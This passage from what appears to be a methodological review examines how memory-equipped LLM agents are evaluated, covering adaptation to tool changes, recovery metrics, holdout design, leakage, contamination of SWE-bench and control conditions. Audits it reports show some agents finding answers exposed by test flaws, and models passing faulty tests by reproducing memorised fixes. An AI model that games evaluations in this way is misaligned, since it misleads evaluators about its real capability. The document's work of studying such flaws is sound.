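A product of fractions shrinks as the run gets longer. An agent with a steady share of 0.8 scores 0.80 after one period, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three, although it behaves no worse. Ye's data show the same effect on the path that returns to group A at turn 40 and stays there. Between the last two periods, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.16, although its share rose slightly from 0.52 to 0.55. Ye therefore compares accuracy only between runs with the same endpoint and uses the share to judge a single change. Another option would be to take the K-th root of the product over K periods, which would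 give the steady agent 0.8 at any length.

The table gives the target share in turns 41 to 65, followed by the completion rate, which is the proportion of turns the agent completed. A turn counts as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and all the supporting tools it needed, and took no forbidden action, such as sending the message.

| Model | Return to A | No change (B) | New group C |
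|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.98 | 0.25 / 0.87 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.40 / 0.66 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.39 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.60 |

Deepseek's share is 0.46 lower than its control, and mimo's is only 0.23 lower. This reverses the order in the last column, which taken alone makes deepseek appear to adapt best to a new group and mimo worst. Mimo's control share was also lower, and all four models lost between half and two thirds of their control share.

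Before the split, mimo was calling both group A and group B, so it was already calling the right group when A started working again. Without the control, its share of 0.82 there could also be mistaken for evidence that it is very good at returning to an old group.

### Settling on one routine or keeping several

Three of the models mostly called the same groups turn after turn. Deepseek tended to choose one group early and stay with it, so its average share of 0.40 for the new group combines runs near 1 with runs near 0. In one of the runs near 0, deepseek chose group A at the start and ignored both later changes. At turn 41 it tried two tools from A, noted that all had failed, took a time from the time-zone tool instead and drafted the message. It did the same in the next 24 turns.

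GPT-5.5 kept to a single routine in only 9% of periods. It usually found the group that worked but continued to call the others. The extra calls lower its target share, take time and cost money, but they don't stop it from finishing the task. Whether this is a fault depends on the application. A company with unreliable suppliers might prefer an agent that tries two of them.

Ye then added a short instruction to the agent's prompt, telling it to reuse the tool that last succeeded, switch to another group as soon as that tool fails, and not mix groups within a turn. The accuracy figures below are averages over all nine endpoints. The completion rates are averages for the last period of each path, from runs without the added instruction.

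| Model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt | Completion, usual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

With the adaptive prompt, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose sixfold, but it had already completed 92% of turns, so users could have noticed only a small improvement. The prompt forbids the habit that had lowered its score. The gain is more substantial for deepseek, whose runs often missed the working group altogether. With the prompt, they no longer did so when the group was new. The prompt hardly changed the results for mimo and gemini, the two less capable models on a general index, but four models are too few to establish a link with capability. The adaptive prompt was tested in eight runs per model, half as many as the usual prompt.

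Under the usual prompt, the two models with the highest set-shifting accuracy have the lowest completion rates. A researcher who reported only accuracy would recommend deepseek over GPT-5.5, even to a company whose customers just want their meetings arranged.

Ye tested several other explanations. In case a bare failure message was too vague, the failed tools in some runs reported that they were temporarily unavailable. This barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5.5 or deepseek. To check whether GPT-5.5 was avoiding group C because of its names, Ye swapped the groups' roles, and whichever group was new still got the lowest share. The contrast between models also appeared in a second harness, with four runs for each of three models and no control branches. These checks are small, but their results are consistent.

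### Branching when the tasks change

For an agent that learns from its tasks, the state to copy is its instruction and memory. The phone company could save both at the end of spring and continue with three copies. One would keep getting mostly picture-message requests, another would get mostly mobile-data requests, and the third would get requests about home broadband, which the agent has never handled.

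Comparing branches is harder here than in Ye's experiment, where users ask for the same things in every branch and the completion rates are directly comparable. The branches here contain different tasks, so all the copies have to take the same held-out test at the same points.

This design would answer the question the telecom study left open. After the sixth batch, Hsu and Lu could have given one copy the two planned batches of mostly mobile-data requests and another copy two more batches of mostly picture-message requests, which would have needed 84 further tasks. Both copies would then have had the same number of updates.

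A control that takes less work keeps the same tasks and changes only their order. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes such an experiment with two agents, one that answers questions about health records and one that plans routes for a car. The researchers sorted each agent's tasks into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another, so the kind of task changed abruptly twice. They compared this with a run in the original order. Both runs contain the same tasks, so their overall difficulty is the same.

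The gap between the two orders was generally small, but this comparison includes an original-order result for only one memory method, which deletes both unhelpful and rarely used memories. For the driving agent, a method that deletes nothing did better in the sorted order than that method did in the original order. This is weak evidence of resilience, because the method that deletes nothing was already slightly ahead without any shift, at 50.9% against 49.8%.

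### Measuring recovery

A single score after a change doesn't show whether the agent is improving. In one branch of Ye's tree, the agent gets another 25 turns with the new group C. Over those turns, Deepseek's target share rose from 0.40 to 0.60, gemini's from 0.23 to 0.37 and GPT-5.5's from 0.25 to 0.39, but mimo's only from 0.17 to 0.20. These averages suggest that some runs find the new group later, although Ye describes routines as forming within a few turns and rarely changing afterwards.

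With a no-shift control, one can define recovery as the closing of a gap. Let $S_0(t)$ be the control's score on the held-out tasks $t$ batches after the split, and $S_1(t)$ the score of the copy that went through the change. The gap is

$$g(t)=S_0(t)-S_1(t)$$

and the agent has recovered when the gap is close to zero and stays there. Comparing the agent with its own score before the change would be less informative. If the control kept improving in the meantime, an agent that had merely regained its old score would still be behind.

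The ranking of two agents can depend on how long after the change they are compared. Suppose one agent's gap is 30, 20, 10 and then 0 points over four batches, while another's stays at 15. The second agent looks better after the first batch but worse by the fourth, although each agent's gaps add up to 60 points. A company that expects the new requests to last a month would choose differently from one that expects them to last a year.

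*ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether the usual way of choosing a memory method also picks the one that recovers best. The protocol marks segments around each shift and scores recovery after it with a measure called Recovery@T. Zhang ranked methods by this score and by long-run accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

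On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations with questions about them, the correlation after an interruption was −0.30, and 60% of comparisons between two methods came out in the opposite order. With five methods, for example, the rankings might look like this:

| Rank by long-run accuracy | Rank by recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 |

Here the squared differences in rank add up to 26, so the correlation is $1-6\times 26/(5\times 24)=-0.30$. Six of the ten pairs change order, and the method that is best in the long run recovers worst.

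However, a correlation of −0.30 is not strong evidence of a true reversal, because correlations between random rankings of five methods have a standard deviation of 0.5. The figure also applies only to simple methods that retrieve memories by matching words. In a further comparison on LoCoMo, Zhang reports that the agreement between rankings fell from 0.94 to 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.37 for the fall. On a second dataset, HaluMem-Long, the correlation was 0.02. It is safer to conclude that long-run accuracy can be a poor guide to recovery, which is a reason to measure both.

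After a change, an agent can succeed as often as before but need more actions to do so. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the identifiers of an agent's tools change during a series of tasks. A written memory reduced the average number of actions Gemini 3.1 Pro needed from 154.9 to 139.9, mostly because the agent repeated fewer calls. The memory seldom led the agent to work out the new identifiers from what it already knew, which would have taken far fewer actions. When the identifiers stayed the same, the agent needed fewer actions per task as the series went on.

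Some changes happen within a single conversation. In *AgentChangeBench*, a simulated user changes goals partway through, and one measure is how long the agent takes to adjust. GPT-4o, now an old model, recovered from 92.2% of the changes in airline bookings, while a Gemini model recovered from 48.6%. *AgentChangeBench* notes that pass@k scores had hidden this difference.

An agent may recover on its own, so researchers also need a control before crediting a repair method with the recovery. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), agents briefly received outdated observations. Across 65 tasks, refreshing the observations after four actions raised success by 13.8 percentage points over matched runs without a refresh. A refresh with its content removed raised it by 10.8 points. The difference of 3.1 points has a confidence interval from −4.6 to 10.8, so it isn't clear that the fresh information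 caused the improvement.

### Which part of memory has to adapt

An agent with memory retrieves old experiences, writes new ones and manages the store, for instance by deciding what to keep. Several of these operations may contribute when the agent recovers. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* tries to separate their effects. The agent first solved programming problems, then switched to mathematics problems partway through the stream. A controller could adjust each operation's settings during the run, and the researchers switched this adaptation on or off separately for each operation.

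The controller uses Thompson sampling to choose a setting for each block of tasks. It estimates how well each setting works and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. Before each block, it draws a plausible value for every setting from these estimates and picks the setting with the highest draw. It therefore uses successful settings more often but still tries uncertain ones occasionally. After the block, it updates its estimates from the results.

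The study compared six conditions: no memory, memory with fixed settings, adaptation of all three operations, and three conditions that isolated one operation each. The researchers ran each condition ten times with 979 tasks per run, for a total of 58,740 tasks. Accuracy on programming was 39% without memory and between 54% and 61% with it. Adapting the settings worked better than leaving them fixed, and adapting how the store was managed brought the largest gain. Most earlier work had adapted only retrieval, which suggests that researchers have neglected a more useful operation.

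After the change to mathematics, all six conditions quickly converged. The underlying model could solve the mathematics problems with little help, so the memory no longer made much difference. The study therefore leaves the question in its title unanswered for a change to harder tasks, when an agent would most need to recover.

Two features of the design would limit what the study could show even if the mathematics were harder. It covers only five of the eight combinations of turning adaptation on or off for three operations, so researchers can't tell whether, say, better writing helps only when management adapts too. It also had no unchanged run for comparison, because every condition switched away from programming. Adaptation can help even without a shift. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), freezing a memory controller halfway through a stream reduced first-attempt success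 by between 0.6 and 5.5 percentage points on four benchmarks, with no deliberate change of task. If an adaptive agent does better than a frozen one after a shift, some of its lead may therefore have nothing to do with the shift.

*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* uses the same change from programming to mathematics to test whether the stored experiences carry over, or the machinery that stores and retrieves them. The study varied the two independently across five memory systems. Agents that could read stored programming experiences but not add to them did little better than agents with no memory. No system's machinery was consistently better after the change. The gains reached 15 percentage points for a small model and 7 for a larger one, which fits the factorial study's finding that memory matters less when the model can already do the task.

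Once an agent starts learning again, old experience may be no better than none. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave an agent the memory built from one user's tasks, then had it work for a second user with very different tasks. When the agent could update this memory, it did about as well as an agent that had started with an empty one. It had recovered from the change of user by the usual standard, but the comparison with an empty memory shows no clear advantage from the earlier experience.

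## Keeping test tasks apart from the tasks an agent has learned from

An agent that has already learned from a test task may score well only because it remembers what to do. Researchers therefore reserve some tasks for testing. The held-out tasks in the telecom study differ from every experience task, but they contain the same kinds of fault. Whether they are new enough depends on what the researchers want to claim about the agent.

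### How new a test task can be

Suppose the phone company's agent has learned from a task in which a customer's picture messages failed because of a loose SIM card. A test task could repeat that fault with a different customer name, combine it with a slow VPN connection, or involve a broadband router instead.

| What is new | A good score is evidence that the agent | It remains open whether the agent |
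|---|---|---|
| Instance: the same request with other names, dates or amounts | does more than repeat a stored answer | can handle any other request |
| Template: a different request in familiar apps | can put its experience of the apps to other uses | can work in other apps |
| Combination: familiar subtasks that have not occurred together | can join repairs it has learned separately | can handle an unfamiliar subtask |
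| App or website | has learned habits that don't depend on one app | can cope with apps built on other conventions |
| Domain | has learned methods that work in more than one field | would succeed in a third field |
| Date: tasks written after the model's training and the agent's tuning | did not see the test beforehand | can handle new kinds of task, as recent tasks may resemble old ones |

A later date can be combined with any of the other rows. The rows are not in order of difficulty. In *MAGNET*, for example, workflow memory helped the smartphone agent in new domains but not in new apps.

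The telecom study tests new combinations of faults. Hsu and Lu drew the held-out and experience tasks from the same groups of subtasks. A held-out task may combine two faults that the agent has met separately, or differ from an experience task by a single fault. GRACE's high score therefore shows that rules learned from some combinations of faults work for others. The study doesn't measure how the agent would handle a fault that never came up in its experience.

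To answer it, the researchers would have to remove every experience task that contains the chosen fault. If no task contains the bad VPN connection fault twice, removing that fault would mean removing about 89 of the 420 experience tasks, most of them from phase B. They would then need replacements from the pool to keep the batches the same size.

Gains on held-out tasks from the benchmarks used for tuning don't guarantee gains on new datasets. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash repeatedly rewrite the harness it worked in. This raised scores on held-out tasks from the tuning benchmarks by 2.75 to 6.41 points in all six settings. They then took two text-classification harnesses tuned on three datasets and tested them on eight new ones. One scored 2.80 points higher than its untuned version, but the other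 scored 2.80 points lower (72.92 against 75.72).

### Matching the holdout to the claim

The principle that a holdout should match an agent's claimed generality goes back to Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the kind of ability each seemed to measure and checked whether each had a holdout suited to that ability.

| Claimed ability | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
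|---|---|---|
| One task, with no change in the data | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit for a stated plan to create a holdout. Seven had no holdout and no stated plan to create one.

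Their main example was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent, STeP, solved 35.8%, over ten points more than the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the tasks in the benchmark. For instance, the agent opened a Reddit user's profile by adding the user's name to the site's address. This method fails if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't work on other sites. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since the developers had set out to build procedures for tasks known in advance. But a company that chose a web agent from the leaderboard would have expected a more general one.

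Later audits have looked mainly for other faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined records of agents' attempts on 15 benchmarks for flaws in the test procedure that affected the score, such as an answer the agent could find. These flaws affected 67% of attempts on two benchmarks and at most 21.7% on the others, including five with no affected attempts. The figures don't estimate how common such flaws are in general, because the auditors had picked out suspicious attempts beforehand for five of the 15 benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The benchmark's makers confirmed all 12, although nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks before release. Neither audit shows whether suitable holdouts have become more common since 2024.

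### Seen and unseen tasks in AppWorld

AppWorld is a benchmark whose official division of tasks covers several levels of novelty. It simulates nine apps for things like email, payments, music and shopping, which an agent operates by writing code. Its 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, and each scenario normally has three variants. The public release has 90 training tasks and 57 development ("dev") tasks, slightly fewer than the original AppWorld paper reports, according to *When Should Agents Think?* (2026). There are two test sets:

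- Test-normal has 168 tasks from new scenarios, so it tests new templates.
- Test-challenge has 417 tasks, each of which requires at least one app that the training tasks don't use.

Researchers disagree about how much test-normal differs from the training tasks. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as drawn from the same distribution. *Metis* (2026) points out that tasks involving several apps are much more common in test-normal than in training, so it would also test how agents handle a different mix of tasks.

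*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, March 2026) compares the same memory on seen and unseen tasks. A GPT-4.1 agent first attempted the training and dev tasks, and a language model turned the records of these attempts into short tips, such as how to recover from a failed login. The agent then received up to five relevant tips at the start of each task. The table gives completion rates in per cent without and with memory. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent solves every variant of it.

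| Tasks | Task completion | Scenario completion |
|---|---|---|
| Dev (57, used to build the memory) | 77.2 → 89.5 (+12.3) | 47.4 → 73.7 (+26.3) |
| Training (90, used to build the memory) | 86.7 → 91.1 (+4.4) | 73.3 → 83.3 (+10.0) |
| Test-normal (168, unseen) | 69.6 → 73.2 (+3.6) | 50.0 → 64.3 (+14.3) |

The gain on seen tasks minus the gain on unseen ones estimates how much of the memory's benefit is specific to the tasks it came from. Between dev and test-normal, this gap is 8.7 points for tasks and 12.0 for scenarios. But dev is small, and its gains amount to seven tasks and five scenarios. Pooling the dev and training tasks gives gains of 7.5 points for tasks and 16.3 for scenarios, which reduces the gaps to 3.9 and 2.0 points.

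The agent also had more room to improve on test-normal. Without memory, it failed 25 of the 147 seen tasks and 51 of the 168 unseen tasks in test-normal. Memory reduced failures by 11 (44%) on the seen tasks and by 6 (12%) on the unseen ones. Measured by percentage reduction, memory was far more useful on the tasks it came from. A tip can describe a sound procedure that few other tasks require, so this difference doesn't mean that the agent had memorised answers.

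Memory also seems to have caused some failures. With memory, the agent completed eight more scenarios on test-normal but only six more tasks. Each newly completed scenario requires at least one newly solved task, so the agent must have failed at least two tasks that it had solved without memory. Chance or a misleading tip could explain this. On the easiest training tasks, its completion rate fell from 100% to 94.4%.

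Fang and colleagues did not report results for test-challenge. *Metis* also left it out, on the grounds that no agent can gather relevant experience of apps it has never used. Two other studies found that memory from the training tasks still helps on test-challenge. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), members of the same IBM group, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 guidelines drawn from its attempts at the training and dev tasks. Choi and colleagues used ACE, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering*, and averaged three runs. The table shows task completion without and with memory.

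| Memory | Test-normal | Test-challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues, guidelines | 79.8 → 89.3 (+9.5) | 60.4 → 72.9 (+12.5) |
| Choi and colleagues, ACE built before the test | 69.6 → 82.7 (+13.1) | 56.7 → 69.0 (+12.3) |
| Choi and colleagues, ACE built during the test | 69.6 → 80.4 (+10.8) | 56.7 → 78.3 (+21.6) |

In the first two rows, the gains on tasks with an unseen app are about as large as the gains on test-normal, probably because many lessons are about habits that help in every app. One guideline, for example, is about fetching long lists that arrive a page at a time. However, AppWorld's apps are all parts of one simulation and may have more in common than apps from different companies would. Most tasks in test-challenge may also use familiar apps alongside the new one. These results are therefore good evidence that memory carries over to new apps within AppWorld, but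 weaker evidence that it carries over to new apps in general.

### The same task returning

A holdout can leak even if its designers never deliberately reuse a task. The simplest leak is a test task that is nearly the same as one the agent has learned from. This happens easily when a benchmark contains several variants of each task and researchers split them at random.

*Metis* measured how much this matters by testing three memory methods on two divisions of AppWorld. The official division keeps all variants of a scenario on one side. For the other, the researchers pooled the training and test-normal tasks and redrew both sets at random. If 168 of the 258 pooled tasks go into the test, the chance that a test task has at least one other variant in the training set is

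$$1-\frac{167}{257}\times\frac{166}{256}\approx 0.58$$

| Method | Gain, official division | Gain, random division |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| SkillX | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Metis | 8.3 | 11.3 |

SkillX, which stores experience as skill documents, looks almost as good as Metis on the random division but keeps less than a third of its gain on the official one. Only part of this drop comes from the missing variants, because the random division also evens out the share of tasks that involve several apps.

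The form of the memory also matters. In a separate experiment on the training tasks, *Metis* compared memory built from all the tasks, including the one being tested, with memory built only from earlier tasks in the stream. Accuracy with the earlier-tasks memory was 22.3 points lower when the memory was executable code and 5.6 points lower when it was text. Some drop is inevitable because an agent at the start of a stream has little to remember, but the much larger drop for code suggests that stored programs fit their original tasks too closely.

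The remedy is to put all variants of a scenario on the same side of the division and to search for near-duplicates. This leaves fewer independent tests. Test-normal has 168 tasks but only 56 scenarios, and an agent that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail all three variants. A strict division also doesn't measure how much an agent gains from having seen a problem before, which matters to companies because their customers often bring the same problems. *Metis* treats the random division as a model of such recurring work. Reporting both scores makes sense, as long as nobody presents the higher one as evidence of generalisation.

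### Test results that reach the memory

An agent that keeps learning during the test gradually turns test tasks into experience tasks. In the last row of the AppWorld table, ACE starts with an empty memory and updates it as the test tasks arrive. Compared with the version that learned only from training tasks, it scores 2.3 points lower on test-normal but 9.3 points higher on test-challenge, probably because it learns about the new apps from the first test tasks that use them. Its 78.3% on test-challenge is a fair measure of learning during the test, but not of performance on unseen apps, because most of those apps were no longer new by the end.

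In a read-only evaluation, the agent can retrieve from its memory but cannot write to it. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its agent this way on household tasks and in a simulated online shop. *Metis* also freezes the memory before the test. Hsu and Lu test saved checkpoints of the instruction.

Even when the agent's memory is frozen, test tasks can affect each other through the environment. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post. Kapoor and colleagues found that when an agent attempts the posting tasks one after another, the later ones are much more likely to fail. Evaluators therefore have to reset the environment between tasks.

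Read-only evaluation requires separate test runs, which can cost more than the learning. In the telecom study, collecting experience and updating the instruction cost about $40 to $43 per learning run, and the held-out tests cost another $52 to $55. Because the memory is frozen, these tests also can't measure how quickly an agent learns from new tasks. Researchers can measure that by scoring the agent on each task before it learns from it, then comparing its scores with those of an agent that starts afresh every time.

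### Choosing a version by its test score

Researchers usually build more than one version of an agent. If they try several on the held-out tasks and report the best, they have used the test to select the agent, even though no test task entered its memory.

Fang and colleagues tried five ways of writing and selecting tips, all on test-normal. The 14.3-point gain in scenario completion came from the best of the five. The average gain across the five was 7.8 points, and one version, which used tips from only the three most similar tasks, did worse than the agent without memory. Some of these methods may really be better than others, but the best one's score is still likely to be too high.

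Data from Jayaram and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much picking the best of five versions inflates the score. When they ran the same DeepSeek agent twice on test-normal, about 32 of the 168 tasks had different outcomes. If these changes are independent and equally likely in both directions, the number of tasks solved in a single run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32/2}=4$. The best score among five equally good versions would then exceed their true average by about 1.16 × 4 ≈ 4.7 tasks, or 2.8 percentage points. Fang and colleagues' headline version solved six more tasks than the baseline, though they used a different model from Jayaram and colleagues.

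The usual remedy is to make choices using a separate set of tasks. Yu and colleagues randomly split their tasks into two halves. Only results from one half may influence which changes the system proposes, which version it keeps, what it writes to memory and when it stops. This leaves only the other half for the final test.

Jayaram and colleagues used up the training and dev tasks building the memory, so they compared versions on test-normal. Because choosing the best version this way can inflate its score, they also report the result of a rule they fixed before any test, which was to give the agent all its guidelines. For gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of their models, the rule raised task completion from 39.9% to 51.2%. The version that did best on the test used about 29 selected guidelines and reached 55.4%. Weaker models may well do better with fewer guidelines, but this comparison can't separate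 a real advantage from a lucky choice. A fixed rule avoids this bias, but it may mean reporting a version that nobody would deploy.

Manual corrections can leak information about test tasks in the same way. Under one of Jayaram and colleagues' guidelines, the agent was to keep fetching pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had solved without memory. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand, and completion of hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. These percentages are consistent with the 63 hard tasks in test-normal. The correction was sensible, but if the failed task came from test-normal, it was no longer held out for the corrected memory.

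### Test material in the model's training data

Even if a benchmark carefully separates training tasks from test tasks, a model may have been trained on the test tasks before anyone built the agent if those tasks are on the internet. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that many companies used to compare coding agents. The tasks come from public software projects, so the original fixes are public too.

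OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs of memorisation. The company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new line of code and its position in the file.

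Faulty tests increased the advantage of remembering a task's original fix. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions. A model that remembers the original fix could pass those tests, even though a competent programmer would probably fail them. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that were difficult for models.

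In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete correction word for word. OpenAI later reported in a new audit that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), the audit appeared on 8 July, found about 30% of the tasks to be broken and led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation. The main problem this time was the quality of the tasks. The rapid rise in the pass rate is not in itself a sign of memorisation, since coding agents improved a great deal over those months.

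Contamination does less damage to an experiment on memory than to a leaderboard, because the agents with and without memory use the same model, and anything it retains from training raises both scores. But higher scores leave less room for improvement, so if the model has already learned most of the benchmark in training, a useful memory can appear to have no benefit.

Benchmark makers can help keep test tasks out of training data by putting the files behind a password or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them. Both take little effort, but a canary string works only if every developer filters for it, and neither helps if the tasks come from public sources. Tasks written after a model's training avoid the problem for that model, but later models may have trained on them, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

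The strongest protection is a private test made from original tasks, which OpenAI recommends despite the expense. SWE-bench Pro already has parts that are not public, and Tessl, a software company, gives its full size as 1,865 tasks. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's first audit, and outsiders could check the examples because the benchmark was public. Users of a private test have to trust that its owner has reviewed it as thoroughly.

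## Control conditions that separate adaptation from memorisation

Suppose the phone company's support agent learns as it works, and its success rate rises from 40% in the first batch of conversations to 65% in the fifth. It may have learned a rule, such as checking the messaging app's permissions first, or it may be repeating a repair that worked for an almost identical customer. It may be doing better only because its prompt now contains thousands of words about phones. The fifth batch may also have had easier problems. Keeping near-duplicates out of the test limits simple recall, but the other explanations apply to new tasks too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers rerun the agent with one part of its experience removed, replaced or frozen.

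### Subtracting what the agent could already do

The basic comparison uses the same agent and the same tasks twice. In the stateful condition, the agent keeps its experience from one task to the next. In the reset condition, it starts each task afresh. The gain on task $t$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{reset}}$$

If the reset agent's success rate also rises, from 40% to 55%, then easier problems account for 15 of the 25 points and the gain in the fifth batch is 10 points. Subtracting the reset agent's score also works when tasks get harder. *ContinualSkillBench* orders the 100 subtasks in each of its five domains from easiest to hardest, so an agent's raw score could fall while it is learning.

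A positive gain means that something the agent carried over was useful, but not what it was. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a stateful agent may carry over its conversation history and the state of its tools as well as its memory. The survey recommends three further comparisons:

- An agent with its full history in the prompt. If a memory system can't beat this, its way of selecting and organising experience adds nothing to the raw text.
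- An agent that retrieves from a fixed collection of documents. If it does equally well, the agent didn't need to gather experience of its own.
- An agent with the same amount of computation but no accumulated experience. Memory systems often make extra model calls, which can raise scores by themselves.

### Tasks that reward experience

An agent can only show a gain from learning if the tasks contain something to learn. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built the six types of task in *Continual Learning Bench* around hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through a series of related problems. They argue that combining tasks from existing benchmarks wouldn't work, because a strong enough model could solve those without learning along the way. Two or three domain experts reviewed each type of task.

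In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those 15 that it leaves unused. An agent that has worked out the naming scheme needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so an agent that still relies on what it remembers will make mistakes.

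The table shows the structure in each type of task and whether the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, benefited from experience.

| Type of task | Hidden structure | Benefit from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | Patterns in demand | Clear |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | Channels that transmitters use | Clear |
| Database queries | Names and formats | Clear, mainly because the reset agent often scored zero |
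| Software engineering | Layout of the code | Little |
| Disease outbreak forecasting | How outbreaks develop | Little |
| Poker | Opponents' strategies | Little |

Even a clear benefit may come from recall. In the spectrum task, the agent receives 90 radio scans and reports which channels are in use. Currently silent transmitters still count, so an agent can improve its score by copying its earlier list and adding newly detected channels. This is useful but doesn't require a general rule. The change to the database is a better test of adaptation.

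To average over such different tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{reset}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, an agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has achieved 0.15/0.60 = 25% of the possible improvement, which is its normalised gain. The next table gives normalised gains in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals from five runs per task. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons.

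| System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 |
| Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2 ± 5.9 | not tested |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6 ± 2.5 | not tested |

No memory system clearly beat plain history in the tests by Asawa and colleagues. Their conclusion that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems is slightly too strong, though, because Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini. ACE cost $62.80 per full run, against $18.40 for plain history with the same model. ACE's gains on AppWorld were relative to an agent without any memory, so plain history might have produced some of them too.

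For a phone company, plain history is more useful as a control than as a product, because months of customer conversations would not fit into a model's context. The streams in this benchmark do fit, since they contain only tens of problems.

A high gain doesn't imply a good agent either. With the notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 9.4% of its possible improvement, but it finished at about the level GPT-5.4 reaches with no experience. Researchers choosing an agent also need the absolute score.

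Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment from the gain on later problems. The first-problem gain shows how much old experience carries over, because the agent has had no feedback yet under the new conditions. The gain on later problems shows how fast it picks up new information. GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on the first problems, either with its full history or with ACE. It improved through repeated practice under the same conditions and lost much of the benefit at each change.

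### Controlling how much earlier work can be reused

If an agent gains nothing from its memory, the memory may be poor, or the tasks may have too little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of task streams to separate these cases. In a compositional stream, later tasks are designed to reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In a naive stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful. For the phone company, a compositional stream might first present loose SIM cards and roaming faults separately, then customers who have both problems.

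Shu and colleagues compared memory designs on programming, research and language tasks. For programming, they used streams from the benchmark BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and held-out tasks from HumanEval-Pro. The naive streams hardly distinguished the memory designs, while the compositional streams showed more clearly which designs could learn. A researcher who tested only on naive streams might have concluded that the choice of memory makes no difference.

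Naive streams are still worth running because they can show when memory hurts performance. Memory often produced only small gains on these streams and on held-out tasks, and it sometimes lowered the score. When there is little to reuse, old notes can't help the agent much but can still mislead it. In a compositional stream, gains from useful notes could hide these losses in the average score. A company whose customers bring both familiar and unfamiliar problems needs results from both kinds of stream.

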